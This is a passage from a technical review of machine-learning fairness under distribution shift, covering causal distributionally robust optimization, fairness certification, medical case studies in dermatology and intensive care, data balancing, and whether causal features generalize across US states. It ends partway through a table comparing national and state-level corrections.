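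Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi's *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* orders these sets from least to most causal knowledge required. For the same radius, each set lies inside the one before it. The first is an ordinary Wasserstein ball. The second respects only the order in which variables can affect one another, and the third respects the causal graph. The fourth also keeps the structural equations fixed, so only the distributions of the noise terms can change. If education has only a weak effect on working hours, for example, the third set would include populations where this effect is strong, but the fourth would not.

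A smaller set makes the model less cautious and usually more accurate, but a wrong assumption then does more harm. The bank in the earlier example uses its model in a country where nationality affects income less than in the country its records come from. The equation for income has changed, so a set that keeps the equations fixed does not contain the new country's distribution, however large the set's radius.

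### Causal DRO against non-causal robust training

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of causal and graph-free robustness. Its method, causal DRO, uses a Wasserstein ball but measures the distance between two people by comparing their noise terms. A person and their counterfactual twin have the same noise terms but different sensitive attributes, so the distance between them is zero.

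They illustrate this with two equations, where G is 1 for men and 0 for women:

education = G + U₁
income = G + 2 × education + U₂

A man with an education of 1 and an income of 1 has U₁ = 0 and U₂ = −2. His female twin has an education of 0 and an income of −2. The usual distance, which adds up the differences in features, is 1 + 3 = 4, so they count as very different people in an ordinary ball. In causal DRO the distance is 0, so even the smallest ball allows any person to be replaced by their twin.

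For a linear causal model and many common losses, the worst case then has a simple form:

average over people of the largest loss among each person and their twins + δ × (a penalty on how strongly the score responds to the noise terms)

where δ is the radius of the ball. The first term discourages the model from treating twins differently. The second discourages predictions that change sharply after a small change in a person's circumstances. The user must supply the causal equations or estimate them from data. The researchers prove that estimated equations are good enough with sufficient data, provided that each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise.

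Causal DRO was compared with three other ways of training logistic regression, and each run was repeated with 100 random seeds. One of the three, adversarial training, moves every record slightly in the direction that raises the loss, so it closely resembles non-causal DRO. Another, by Ross and colleagues, favours models under which people could get a positive decision by making small changes. The table gives each model's accuracy and the share of people whose decision would change if their sensitive attribute changed. That attribute was sex for Adult and COMPAS.

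| Training | Adult: accuracy | Adult: changed | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: changed | Synthetic: accuracy | Synthetic: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79% | 2% | 68% | 22% | 69% | 38% |
| Adversarial | 79% | 4% | 67% | 16% | 67% | 19% |
| Ross and colleagues | 78% | 3% | 67% | 30% | 69% | 43% |
| Causal DRO | 73% | 0% | 66% | 1% | 66% | 3% |

Causal DRO was by far the fairest on COMPAS and the synthetic data, and lost two or three points of accuracy. On Adult there was little unfairness to remove, and accuracy fell by six points to 73%, which is probably lower than labelling everyone as low-income would have achieved.

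The evaluation favours the causal method because Ehyaei and colleagues calculated each person's twin from a fitted causal model, and causal DRO trained against the twins from that same model. The other methods had no information about the twins. On real data, the result therefore shows that causal DRO achieved what it was trained to do, but it doesn't show that its twins resemble real counterfactuals. In the Adult model, a person's age has no effect on their marital status, which is hard to believe. The researchers themselves suggest that linear equations fit Adult poorly.

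The synthetic data are better evidence because the researchers wrote the linear equations that generated them, so the true twins are known. Adversarial training halved the share of changed decisions but left it at 19%, six times that of causal DRO. Protection against small changes in features does not amount to counterfactual fairness when the sensitive attribute causes large changes.

The experiments did not compare causal DRO with a plain counterfactually fair predictor, such as the residual method of Kusner and colleagues, which should also leave few decisions that depend on sex. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the robust part of causal DRO adds anything. There are some signs that it added little on real data. The share of people whose decision could change after a small change in other features was 4% for every method on COMPAS, and on Adult it was slightly higher for causal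 DRO than for ERM. The experiments also included no distribution shift, so they don't test whether causal DRO would keep group gaps smaller in a new population.

### Certifying a fairness gap

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use distributionally robust optimization to audit how large a finished model's fairness gap could become. They search a Wasserstein ball around the audit data for the population with the widest gap. If that gap is at most ε, the auditor can certify the model at level ε. The method works for demographic parity, equalized odds and similar group criteria.

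If a lender approves men more often than women, the audit finds the widest gap by first measuring how far each applicant is from the model's decision boundary. It then moves rejected men across the boundary to approval and approved women across it to rejection, starting with those who change the gap most for the distance moved. It stops when the total distance reaches the ball's limit. Sorting the applicants is fast, and measuring their distances takes the most computation.

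Small groups are the hardest to certify. If no applicant can move further than δ, the demographic parity gap in the worst case is at most

current gap + (share of people within δ of the boundary) / (share of people in the smaller group)

If 2% of applicants are that close to the boundary, the second term is 0.04 when the groups are equally large, but 0.20 when the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants. A few borderline decisions can change a small group's approval rate considerably, so the certificate is weakest for its members.

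Even without a shift, a single audit can mislead. The researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 people from each of several standard data sets, including Adult, and the measured gaps varied widely even when the model stayed the same. In another experiment, they trained 10,000 models on samples of 1,000 people from a data set of home-equity loans. The worst-case gap calculated from a sample was usually larger than the gap in the full data, as a certificate requires. But because the samples came from the full data, the experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a move to another country or a later year.

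The certificate also assumes that the share of people with each combination of group and outcome stays fixed, because the ball allows people's features to change but not their sensitive attribute or outcome. The certificate doesn't cover a hospital where a disease is more common in one group than it was in the audit data. This matters for demographic parity because, if sick people are more likely to be flagged, a rise in disease in one group raises that group's rate of positive predictions.

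### Stability when the mix changes

Taturyan and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption. They let the sizes of the groups change and hold everything within each group fixed, as group DRO does. But they ask for a stable rate of positive predictions, not a low worst-case loss. If group 1 makes up a share m of the population, and the model approves a share r₀ of group 0 and r₁ of group 1, the overall approval rate is

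r₀ + m(r₁ − r₀)

If the two groups' approval rates are 80% and 40%, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as m goes from 0 to 1. This 40-point drop is the largest possible change, and it equals the demographic parity gap. A model's approval rate therefore stays the same for every mix if and only if the model satisfies demographic parity. The same reasoning, applied only to people with positive outcomes, gives equal true-positive rates, one of the two requirements of equalized odds.

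Group DRO does not constrain approval rates. A model can have the same loss in both groups but approve them at different rates, so its overall approval rate will drift as the mix of groups changes. A lender with a fixed budget would notice this even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

Taturyan and colleagues therefore train a model to keep its approval rate close to a target t at every mix. They reweight the training data to 30 different mixes and fit a logistic regression to each. They then take a weighted average of the models' predictions, choosing the weights to keep the loss low and the approval rate near t. Since the formula is linear in m, the rate can equal t at every mix only if both groups have an approval rate of t. They are thus aiming for demographic parity at a fixed level, and any other method that gave both groups a rate of t would have the same guarantee.

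On Adult and COMPAS, this method kept the approval rate closer to the target t than any competitor. On COMPAS, it also combined accuracy and fairness better than two standard fairness methods, but on Adult it lost more accuracy than they did in reaching demographic parity. A variant based on DRO kept its approval rate almost constant as the mix changed, but some way from t. As with causal DRO, the choice of measure helps explain the result, because the standard methods were not trained to reach t. The researchers also simulated the changes in mix by reweighting the test data, so the assumption that nothing changes within groups was true by construction.

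They relaxed that assumption by training on census data from California and testing in 11 other states with different shares of White residents. Their method again stayed closest to its target, but its approval rate was no longer constant. People of the same race also differ from state to state, and neither the method's guarantee nor group DRO's covers that kind of change.

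## Fairness that did not survive a shift, in two medical tasks

Neither of those guarantees covers a change within groups, and such changes are common in medicine. At a second hospital, patients of the same age may have different diseases, receive different treatments and be photographed with different cameras. Schrouff and colleagues classify shifts by adding an environment node S to the causal graph. They studied two medical models whose fairness did not carry over to a new setting.

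### Skin conditions in the United States and Colombia

The first model predicts a patient's skin condition from one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. It chooses among 26 common conditions and a category for all others. The researchers trained ten copies of the model on 12,024 adult cases from a US teledermatology service, then tested them on 1,924 more US cases and 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The table gives the average accuracy for adults.

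| Age | US | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |

The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US, 12.86 in Colombia, and about 21 at skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. An auditor with only the US data would have had no reason to worry about age.

Other gaps did not widen. The difference between women and men was about 1 point in both countries. The largest difference between skin types was 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia, although the group with the darkest skin had only 53 US cases.

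Adding the Australian cases made the training data more varied and roughly doubled its size, but the age gap in Colombia was still 11.4 points. That figure seems to count only the model's first guess. If so, the extra data made almost no difference, because the original gap by that measure was 11.5 points.

### General and cardiac intensive care

The second model uses the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 17,641 patients in the general units of one Boston hospital and tested it on 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units.

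The model's overall accuracy rose slightly from the general units to the cardiac units, from 78.6% to 79.7%. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but it no longer affected the same people. For patients aged 45 to 64, accuracy went from 78.8% in the general units, close to the oldest group's 76.6%, to 83.2% in the cardiac units, close to the youngest group's 82.5%.

The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This correction needs no causal graph. It cut the age gap in accuracy in those units from 7 points to 0.8 and the equalized odds gap almost to zero. In the cardiac units, however, the accuracy gap grew from 7 points to 11.4, and the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16. A similar correction for demographic parity removed the gap in the general units, but the gap in the cardiac units went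 from 0.066 to 0.078, a change within the variation between runs.

A likely reason for the harm is that the correction offsets the errors the model made for each age group in the general units. Where the errors follow a different pattern, the same adjustment can push a group's predictions in the wrong direction.

### When gaps carry over

Write V for the model's inputs, and let S be 0 in the training setting and 1 in the new one. Three conditions determine what is certain to stay the same:

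- The error rate among people with the same inputs doesn't change if Y is independent of S given V.
- The demographic parity gap doesn't change if V is independent of S given A.
- The equalized odds gap doesn't change if V is independent of S given A and Y.

A causal graph shows which of these conditions hold. If S has an arrow only to age, the sensitive attribute, the shift is purely demographic and both gaps carry over. If S also has an arrow to treatments, patients of the same age receive different treatments in the two settings. Neither gap is then guaranteed to carry over for a model that uses treatments as an input.

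The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The intensive-care model's equalized odds gap did not change significantly before the correction, even though its inputs failed the third condition.

None of the three conditions covers the accuracy gap between groups, the measure that grew in Colombia. The first concerns people with the same inputs, so a group's overall accuracy can still fall if more of its members have inputs that make prediction hard. The gap is certain to stay the same only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes does not change within each group.

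### Testing which parts of the data changed

Comparing the two settings one variable at a time would not show which variables S has arrows to. Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger and 30% of older patients at each of two hospitals. If 80% of patients are younger at the first hospital and 40% at the second, the disease affects 14% of all patients at the first and 22% at the second. Both age and the disease rate differ between the hospitals, but S has an arrow only to age, because age accounts for the whole difference in the disease rate.

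Schrouff and colleagues remove such indirect differences by reweighting. For each variable in the graph, their test has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell the two settings apart using only the variable's parents.
2. Use the classifier to weight the records so that the parents have the same distribution in both settings.
3. Compare the weighted averages of the variable, and repeat the comparison on many resamples of the data.

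In the example, the weights count younger and older patients equally, which gives a disease rate of 20% at both hospitals. The test therefore finds no arrow from S to the disease. For photographs, the researchers compare the outputs of a model that predicts the skin condition, because they cannot usefully test millions of pixels one by one.

They checked the test on data with known answers. When they compared the US cases with themselves, the test gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. When they removed some younger acne patients from one sample, the test detected the changes in age and acne and found no change in the images.

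The table shows what the tests found in the two medical tasks.

| Part of the data | Skin conditions | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Older patients in Colombia | Older patients and more men in cardiac units |
| Medical history | Not available for Colombia | 5 of 30 conditions differ |
| Treatments | Not in the graph | Differ |
| Images, or lab results and vital signs | Images differ | No difference found |
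| Outcome | 3 of 27 skin conditions differ | No difference found |

Both shifts are compound. For a model that uses all the inputs, none of the three conditions holds in dermatology. In intensive care, the tests do not reject the first condition, but the two conditions for fairness gaps fail, so the researchers expected a correction made in the general units to fail in the cardiac ones.

The two "no difference found" entries are weak evidence. A classifier could identify the type of unit with 87% accuracy from age, medical history and treatments. Few patients in one type of unit therefore resembled those in the other, which leaves little to compare after reweighting. The researchers recommend using the test to find problems, not to certify part of the data as stable.

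The arrows from S in intensive care do not necessarily represent causal effects. Doctors send patients to a cardiac unit because of heart trouble, and this reason for admission, which the model did not have, affects almost everything else in the records. The arrow from S to medical history therefore represents an association, not an effect of the unit. This association is enough to predict that fairness gaps may change, but not to explain them.

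### Selecting stable features

A causal graph can also guide the choice of features. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, look for a set of features that satisfies both the first condition above and the condition for the chosen fairness criterion. Their algorithm ranks all possible feature sets by prediction error in the training setting and picks the first set that the graph shows to be stable. It then trains a model on those features with a fairness constraint. If no set qualifies, it reports that there is no solution.

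A simulated flu test illustrates the method. The inputs are a person's age group, exposure to the virus and temperature. Clinicians measure temperature at some sites, and patients report their own at others. A model that relies on temperature would go wrong at a site with a different practice, so the method uses only age group and exposure. When the sites differed greatly, the resulting model was more accurate than one with all the features, and its equalized odds gap stayed small. A model with the same two features but no fairness constraint was accurate but unfair. When the sites differed only slightly, dropping temperature reduced accuracy, and the protection it gave was unnecessary.

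The method needs no data from the new setting. Among all classifiers that meet the fairness criterion, it is guaranteed to select the one with the lowest worst-case error over every population that satisfies the two conditions. This resembles distributionally robust optimization, but a graph defines the set of populations instead of a radius, so temperature readings may change by any amount. Singh and colleagues prove the guarantee for demographic parity, equal true-positive rates and equal true-negative rates, but not for equalized odds, which their main experiments use.

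In their medical experiment, they predicted acute kidney injury for about 24,000 patients from the same hospital database, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They created the shift artificially by reducing the share of women in the training data from 40% to 25% and deleting one blood test's results for half of the patients in the test set. According to the graph, a stable model should ignore that blood test. The final model reduced the violation of equalized odds by 47% and lowered the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of accuracy, by 0.8%.

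The comparison seems to be with a model that had the same features but no fairness constraint, since models with all the features were less accurate. The graph therefore kept accuracy stable, and the constraint, which any developer could add, narrowed the gap. The researchers also knew exactly what would change because they had arranged it, whereas a hospital seldom knows this.

For the cardiac units, the method finds no usable features. Medical history and treatments depend directly on S. Lab results and vital signs depend on history and treatments, so they vary with S too. Only age and sex remain. But among patients of the same age and sex, length of stay still depends on the unit through their history and treatments, so the first condition fails. In dermatology, the method fails because S has an arrow to the outcome itself.

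Schrouff and colleagues worked out which inputs the method allows under simpler shifts. In their table, X is all the features together. The criterion is equalized odds when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and demographic parity when the features cause the outcome.

| What changes | Outcome causes features | Features cause outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | X | X and A |
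| Features only | A | Nothing |
| Outcome only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Several at once | Nothing | Nothing |

Treating the features as one block rules out dropping a single unstable feature, which is how the method succeeded with flu and kidney injury. This limitation is less serious than it looks, because under a demographic shift alone every model's gaps carry over anyway, so the first row gives little reason to select features for fairness.

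The intensive-care case counts against both kinds of method. The correction without a graph widened the gap in the new setting and gave no warning. The graph-based method would have produced no model, which is safer than a false assurance but no help to a hospital that needs predictions.

The rough graph still helped diagnose the fairness problem, because it separated differences due to age from other changes and showed that a correction in the old setting was unlikely to work. Schrouff and colleagues suggest remedies outside the algorithm, such as collecting data early from the places where a hospital plans to use the model and monitoring its fairness afterwards.

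### When a disease becomes more common in one group

Some shifts preserve the equalized odds gap. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* studies one in which the outcome becomes more or less common within each group, while the features keep the same distribution among people with the same group and outcome. For example, a disease might spread in one group without changing its symptoms. Group DRO makes the same assumption about the features when its groups combine the sensitive attribute with the outcome.

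Demographic parity has no such protection. A group's selection rate, meaning its rate of positive predictions, is

prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Suppose two groups both have a prevalence of 0.2, and a model has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 in each. The model selects 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 of each group. If prevalence in the first group rises to 0.4, its selection rate becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. Equalized odds still holds, but the demographic parity gap is now 0.14.

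Calibration also fails, as it usually does when groups have equal error rates but different outcome rates. Accuracy differs slightly between the groups, at 86% and 88%. An auditor who measured anything other than error rates by outcome would therefore see a new disparity, although the model's error rates for sick and healthy people in each group have not changed.

The paper proves that a fixed classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after the change only if it is uninformative or the changes in prevalence happen to balance. With the rates above, they would balance only if prevalence rose by the same number of points in both groups.

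Demographic parity can be restored without labels from the new setting. The paper's method estimates each group's new prevalence from unlabelled records, corrects the predicted probabilities and chooses a separate threshold for each group. On versions of the Adult dataset with prevalences of 15% and 40%, this reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013, but also reduced accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. On artificial data, it reduced the gap from 0.106 to 0.020, while simply setting thresholds to equalize selection rates reduced it to 0.023. Equalized odds would have survived the shift, but the correction raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

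The researchers created these shifts by resampling, which made their assumption true. The assumption was probably false in Colombia, because the images differed even among patients with the same skin condition, age and sex. So a hospital that expects a disease to become more common can't conclude from that alone that equalized odds is safe.

### Balancing the data

Another remedy without a graph is to balance the training data until the outcome is equally common in every group. The developer gives each record the weight

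P(Y) × P(A) / P(Y, A)

or resamples the records in these proportions. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that the success of this method depends on how the data arose.

Balancing does not necessarily remove the unwanted arrow from the causal graph. Suppose an employer's records cover 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is qualified. The employer hired 40 qualified and 20 unqualified men, but only 20 qualified women and no unqualified ones. Since the employer hired 80 of the 200 people, balancing makes the hiring rate 40% for both sexes. Each hired woman then counts as two people, and each hired man as two-thirds of a person.

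The weights also create a relationship between sex and qualifications that wasn't in the original records. In the balanced data, 62.5% of the women are qualified, compared with 42% of the men. Removing the arrow from sex to hiring would have left sex and qualifications unrelated. If the developer now adds a penalty for different average predictions between men and women, the model can't make full use of the information about qualifications.

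Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on pictures of handwritten digits, which the model had to classify as smaller or larger than five. Red or blue noise in each picture stood in for the sensitive attribute, and its colour was linked to the correct answer. They also tested predictions of whether readers found Amazon reviews helpful, using artificial changes to common words instead of coloured noise. The table gives results on test data without the unwanted link.

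| Training data | Accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, not balanced | 72% | 38% | 0.54 |
| Digits, balanced | 88% | 84% | 0.02 |
| Digits with a second misleading mark, balanced | 65% | 56% | 0.09 |
| Digits whose answer affects the colour, balanced | 67% | 0% | 0.55 |
| Reviews, balanced | 58% | 40% | 0.06 |

Balancing worked well for the ordinary digits, where the answer determined the digit's shape and colour was only associated with the answer. It worked less well when a green cross was also linked to the answer, because the weights accounted only for colour. It failed completely when colour depended on both the answer and the attribute, because no reweighting could separate the two.

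The reviews resemble the hiring example because the text affects the rating. Balancing the data narrowed the gap, but a fairness penalty on the original data gave more accurate models. Combining moderate penalties with balancing made performance less stable than using the penalty alone. A developer who combines two remedies without knowing the causal structure can therefore end up with a worse model than either remedy would have given alone.

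Investigating such a failure doesn't always require a full causal graph. In a set of celebrity photographs, about half of the women and 7% of the men have blond hair, and a model has to recognize blond hair equally well in both groups. Balancing narrowed the equalized odds gap from 0.24 to 0.13, and starting from a network pretrained on a large image collection narrowed it only to 0.11.

The researchers then tried a fairness penalty on the unbalanced photographs. The gap fell to 0.001, but accuracy in the worst group was 15%. They took this as a sign that something other than gender was also linked to hair colour. This is plausible, though they found no single attribute that could explain the pattern.

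### What an accuracy gap means

Even the best possible model can be more accurate for one group than another. Suppose a given reading of a blood marker implies the same risk of disease in two groups. In the first group, half the people have a reading that implies a 10% risk and half have one that implies 90%. In the second, half have a reading that implies 40% and half have one that implies 60%. The best yes-or-no prediction is wrong for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. This 30-point gap comes from the readings, and no model using only this marker could lower either error rate.

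Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, therefore recommend a second comparison alongside the usual one. An auditor reweights the whole population to resemble a group in some respect, then compares the model's performance on the two. If the gap disappears, the difference in that respect explains it. The right choice of variable depends on the causal structure:

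| How the groups differ | What explains the gap |
|---|---|
| Different features, but the same link from features to outcome | The features |
| Different outcome rates, but the same link from outcome to features | The outcome, if the model does not use A |
| Any other way | The risk score, if the model is the best possible for each group |

Some of the 12.86-point gap in Colombia might remain with any model, because older patients there may have conditions that are harder to recognize in photographs. But the mix of conditions does not explain everything, since the model's accuracy on one type of harmless growth rose with age in Colombia but not in the US, although the number of cases was small.

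Reweighting can also test a causal assumption when nobody knows the graph. Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census surveys. When they predicted income, people's features explained much of the difference in model performance between racial groups. When they predicted enrolment in public health insurance, the features generally did not explain the difference, and adding race to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group. Enrolment must therefore depend on race, or on something associated with race that the test doesn't identify, even among people with the same recorded features.

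These comparisons can miss two problems. A poor model that does not use the sensitive attribute can pass the test based on features, because it may be equally bad for everyone with the same features. The second problem, selection bias, is harder to deal with. If inclusion in the data depends on both the outcome and the group, even the best model for each group in the data can be miscalibrated in the population. An auditor cannot detect this from the data without knowing how people were selected.

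*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) goes further and proposes a "no fair lunch" principle. Any data set is compatible with opposing causal models, and a correction that is right under one can be wrong under another. Jones and Glocker conclude that all methods for reducing bias, and all metrics for measuring it, rely on causal assumptions. Their medical examples include clinics that refer patients for scans at different stages of a disease, groups with unequal access to healthcare, and software that extracts diagnoses less reliably from reports in one language than in another. All three can link a patient's group to the recorded diagnosis, but only the last is a reason to improve the labels.

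The claim about metrics is too strong in one respect, because anyone with labelled cases from Colombia can calculate the age gap there without causal assumptions. Deciding whether the gap is unfair and how to close it does require them.

The principle applies more clearly to methods that remove sensitive information from what an image model learns. These methods need no graph, but Jones and Glocker prove that when the new data resemble the training data, removing information an ordinary model would have used also loses something useful for prediction. Removal can help only if the information was misleading and the misleading link will be absent in the new setting.

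They trained models on medical images with artificial biases and tested them on unbiased images. Removing sensitive information helped the disadvantaged group when a network could easily identify a patient's group, as with sex in chest X-rays, but reduced accuracy for both groups when this was hard, as with sex in photographs of the retina. The results also varied considerably with the kind of bias, which cannot be determined from the training images alone.

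## Whether causal predictors hold up better across US states and other domains

The graph-based method for selecting features required knowing which variables would change at the new site. A simpler causal approach is to predict an outcome only from its causes, which doesn't require that knowledge. If education affects income in the same way everywhere, a model that uses only the causes of income should still work in a new state, however different the people there are. The survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) recommends causal features for this reason.

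"Causal" here refers to causes of the outcome, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns effects of the sensitive attribute. Working hours, for example, are a cause of income and probably an effect of sex, so a model that uses them can be stable without being counterfactually fair. Gaps between groups can also change from state to state even when the model is stable. If women work shorter hours in the new state than in the original one, a stable model will predict high incomes for fewer of them, and the demographic parity gap may widen.

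### Why causes should be stable

The theory assumes that P(Y | parents of Y) is the same in every domain, such as a state or hospital. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives two further conditions: the data must include all the direct causes of Y, and the domains may differ only through interventions on the features. Under these conditions, a model based on the causes has the lowest worst-case error over all such interventions, however large.

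Suppose the severity of a disease is Y = X₁ + U, where X₁ is a patient's exposure to a toxin, and a blood test gives the reading X₂ = Y + V. The noise terms U and V each have variance 1. A causal model, which uses X₁ alone as its prediction of Y, has a mean squared error of 1 at every clinic. The best model with both inputs predicts (X₁ + X₂)/2 and has an error of 0.5. At a clinic with a less precise test, where V has variance v, the second model's error is (1 + v)/4. The causal model is safer if the test could be arbitrarily bad, but it is more accurate only if v is above 3, which is triple the original variance. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features did best only under a strong shift.

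### Looking for stability without a graph

Researchers seldom know all the causes of an outcome, so several methods look for relationships between features and the outcome that stay stable across environments. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks for sets of features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. With 20 features, there are about a million sets to consider.

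Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids this search. It learns a representation φ(X), a new set of features calculated from the old ones, together with a predictor w:

minimize the total loss of w(φ(X)) over all environments, where w must be the best predictor from φ(X) in each environment separately

Risk extrapolation (REx) instead penalizes differences in loss between environments.

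Suppose the training data come from two clinics where V has variances of 1 and 3. The best weight on the blood test is 1/(1 + v), which is 0.5 at the first clinic and 0.25 at the second. No predictor that uses the test is best at both, so IRM should discard it and keep X₁. If both clinics used the same test, nothing would lead IRM to discard it, and the model would predict poorly at a third clinic with a much worse test. The training environments must therefore already differ in the ways that will matter later. The relation between causes and outcome must also be the same at every clinic, and it is not if clinics grade severity differently.

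### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the theory on 16 tasks from health care, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set covers several domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes data. The researchers trained about 42,000 models of many types, including boosted trees, neural networks and group DRO.

The researchers chose features by reading the research on each outcome and consulting a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. Arguably causal features also include those that plausibly affect the outcome and those where the effect could run both ways. When the outcome is diabetes, education and former smoking count as causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure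 is classed as anti-causal, meaning that it is an effect of diabetes.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Allowing for statistical error, models with all the features were the most accurate in every task, both in the domain they were trained on and in new domains. Models with arguably causal features came second, and models with causal features came last. In seven tasks, models with all the features also lost significantly less accuracy in new domains than models with causal features. Causal features led to a smaller loss only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the majority outcome for nearly everyone.

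Part of this is unsurprising, because five features out of 7,491 cannot carry much information. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. The strict selection probably also left out some direct causes, which would violate one of the theory's conditions. The arguably causal features are a fairer test, because there are more of them and they should include most of the recorded causes. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using these features had a loss of accuracy indistinguishable from that of models using all features, so choosing features on causal grounds did not make accuracy more stable.

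Five tasks included effects of the outcome as features. Adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks, even though on their own they predicted no better than a constant in the training domain and, in two tasks, did extremely badly in new domains.

Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM, REx and three related methods. None of them improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. An earlier version of the study, *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (2024), did report that IRM lost unusually little accuracy on the income task. Causal discovery methods did no better. PC classified features as direct causes in 4 of 14 tasks, FCI in 1 of 14 and ICP in 1 of 6. For unemployment, PC selected occupation and the number of weeks worked in the past year, but the second is more plausibly a result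 of unemployment.

Because Nastl and Hardt expected to have misclassified some features, they repeated the tests after dropping each causal feature in turn and after adding single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost no selection beat the full feature set. The exception was predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where models did better in new domains without the feature recording which skill the question tests. That skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so the exception doesn't support the claim that causal predictors generalize better.

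A possible explanation is that many domains differ mainly in how common each combination of features is. In that case, the full set of features relates to the outcome in the same way everywhere, so the best predictor in one domain is the best in all. Causal effects can also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite research suggesting that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but much less in California.

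They question whether typical tabular data meet the theory's conditions, but do not dispute the theory itself. They name two tasks where causal methods may still help, one of which is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals. Hospital records can make asthma look protective, because doctors treat pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively.

The study's main limitation for fairness is that it measures accuracy and not gaps between groups. Its results don't rule out that a less accurate causal model could have gaps that vary less across domains.

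### A reply with a few labelled cases

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, come closest to a reply. They accept that ordinary training frequently beats invariance methods on realistic data. One reason they give is that the training domains usually don't reveal which features are invariant. The other is that even when they do, those features may predict poorly where someone wants to use the model.

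Their remedy is to add a few labelled cases from that place. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms. The new patients have different skin tones, which changes one symptom, but nobody knows whether the other has changed too. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to two models, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the other symptom. They then use the labelled cases to choose between the two.

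For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that this works if the candidates' errors differ by at least roughly

log(number of candidates) / (number of new cases)

and that no algorithm can choose reliably if they differ by less. In favourable conditions, with plenty of old data, the number of new cases needed is of order d instead of d/ε, where d is the number of features and ε the tolerated excess error. With 20 features and a tolerance of 0.05, that is 20 cases instead of 400, leaving out constants. Large shifts make the candidates' errors differ more, so causal knowledge helps most when a model moves to a very different place.

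*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports gains without new labels, using constraints derived from a causal graph. Of the methods compared, its method had the highest accuracy in the worst domain but was only competitive on average. Neither paper's argument for causal knowledge concerns gaps between groups.

### Fairness gaps across states and years

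The best evidence on such gaps comes from US census surveys. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced new data sets to replace Adult, whose $50,000 income threshold is misleading. In 1994 only about 11% of women and 12% of Black people earned more than that, so a model that predicts low incomes for them is usually right. A standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall and 93% accurate for women. Enforcing demographic parity also reduced accuracy noticeably less at that threshold than at one near $25,000.

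The new data cover five prediction tasks, every state and the years 2014 to 2018. Ding and colleagues first trained and tested income models within each state. One correction, which recodes the features to reduce the influence of race, narrowed the parity gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Setting separate thresholds for each group lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others. When they applied the models to other states, accuracy and the parity gap could each rise or fall. A model with equal rates in the state where it was trained could have a clear gap elsewhere.

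Shifts over time did much less damage. A national model trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy by 2018, but its parity gap hardly changed, with or without a correction. Averaging over the whole country may explain some of this stability. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) shows that the parity gap between men and women can widen when models trained on a single state's 2014 data are reused in 2018.

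Ding and colleagues also compared a single national correction with a separate one for each state. The gaps below are the differences between White and Black people in the rate of predicted high incomes.

| Correction | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
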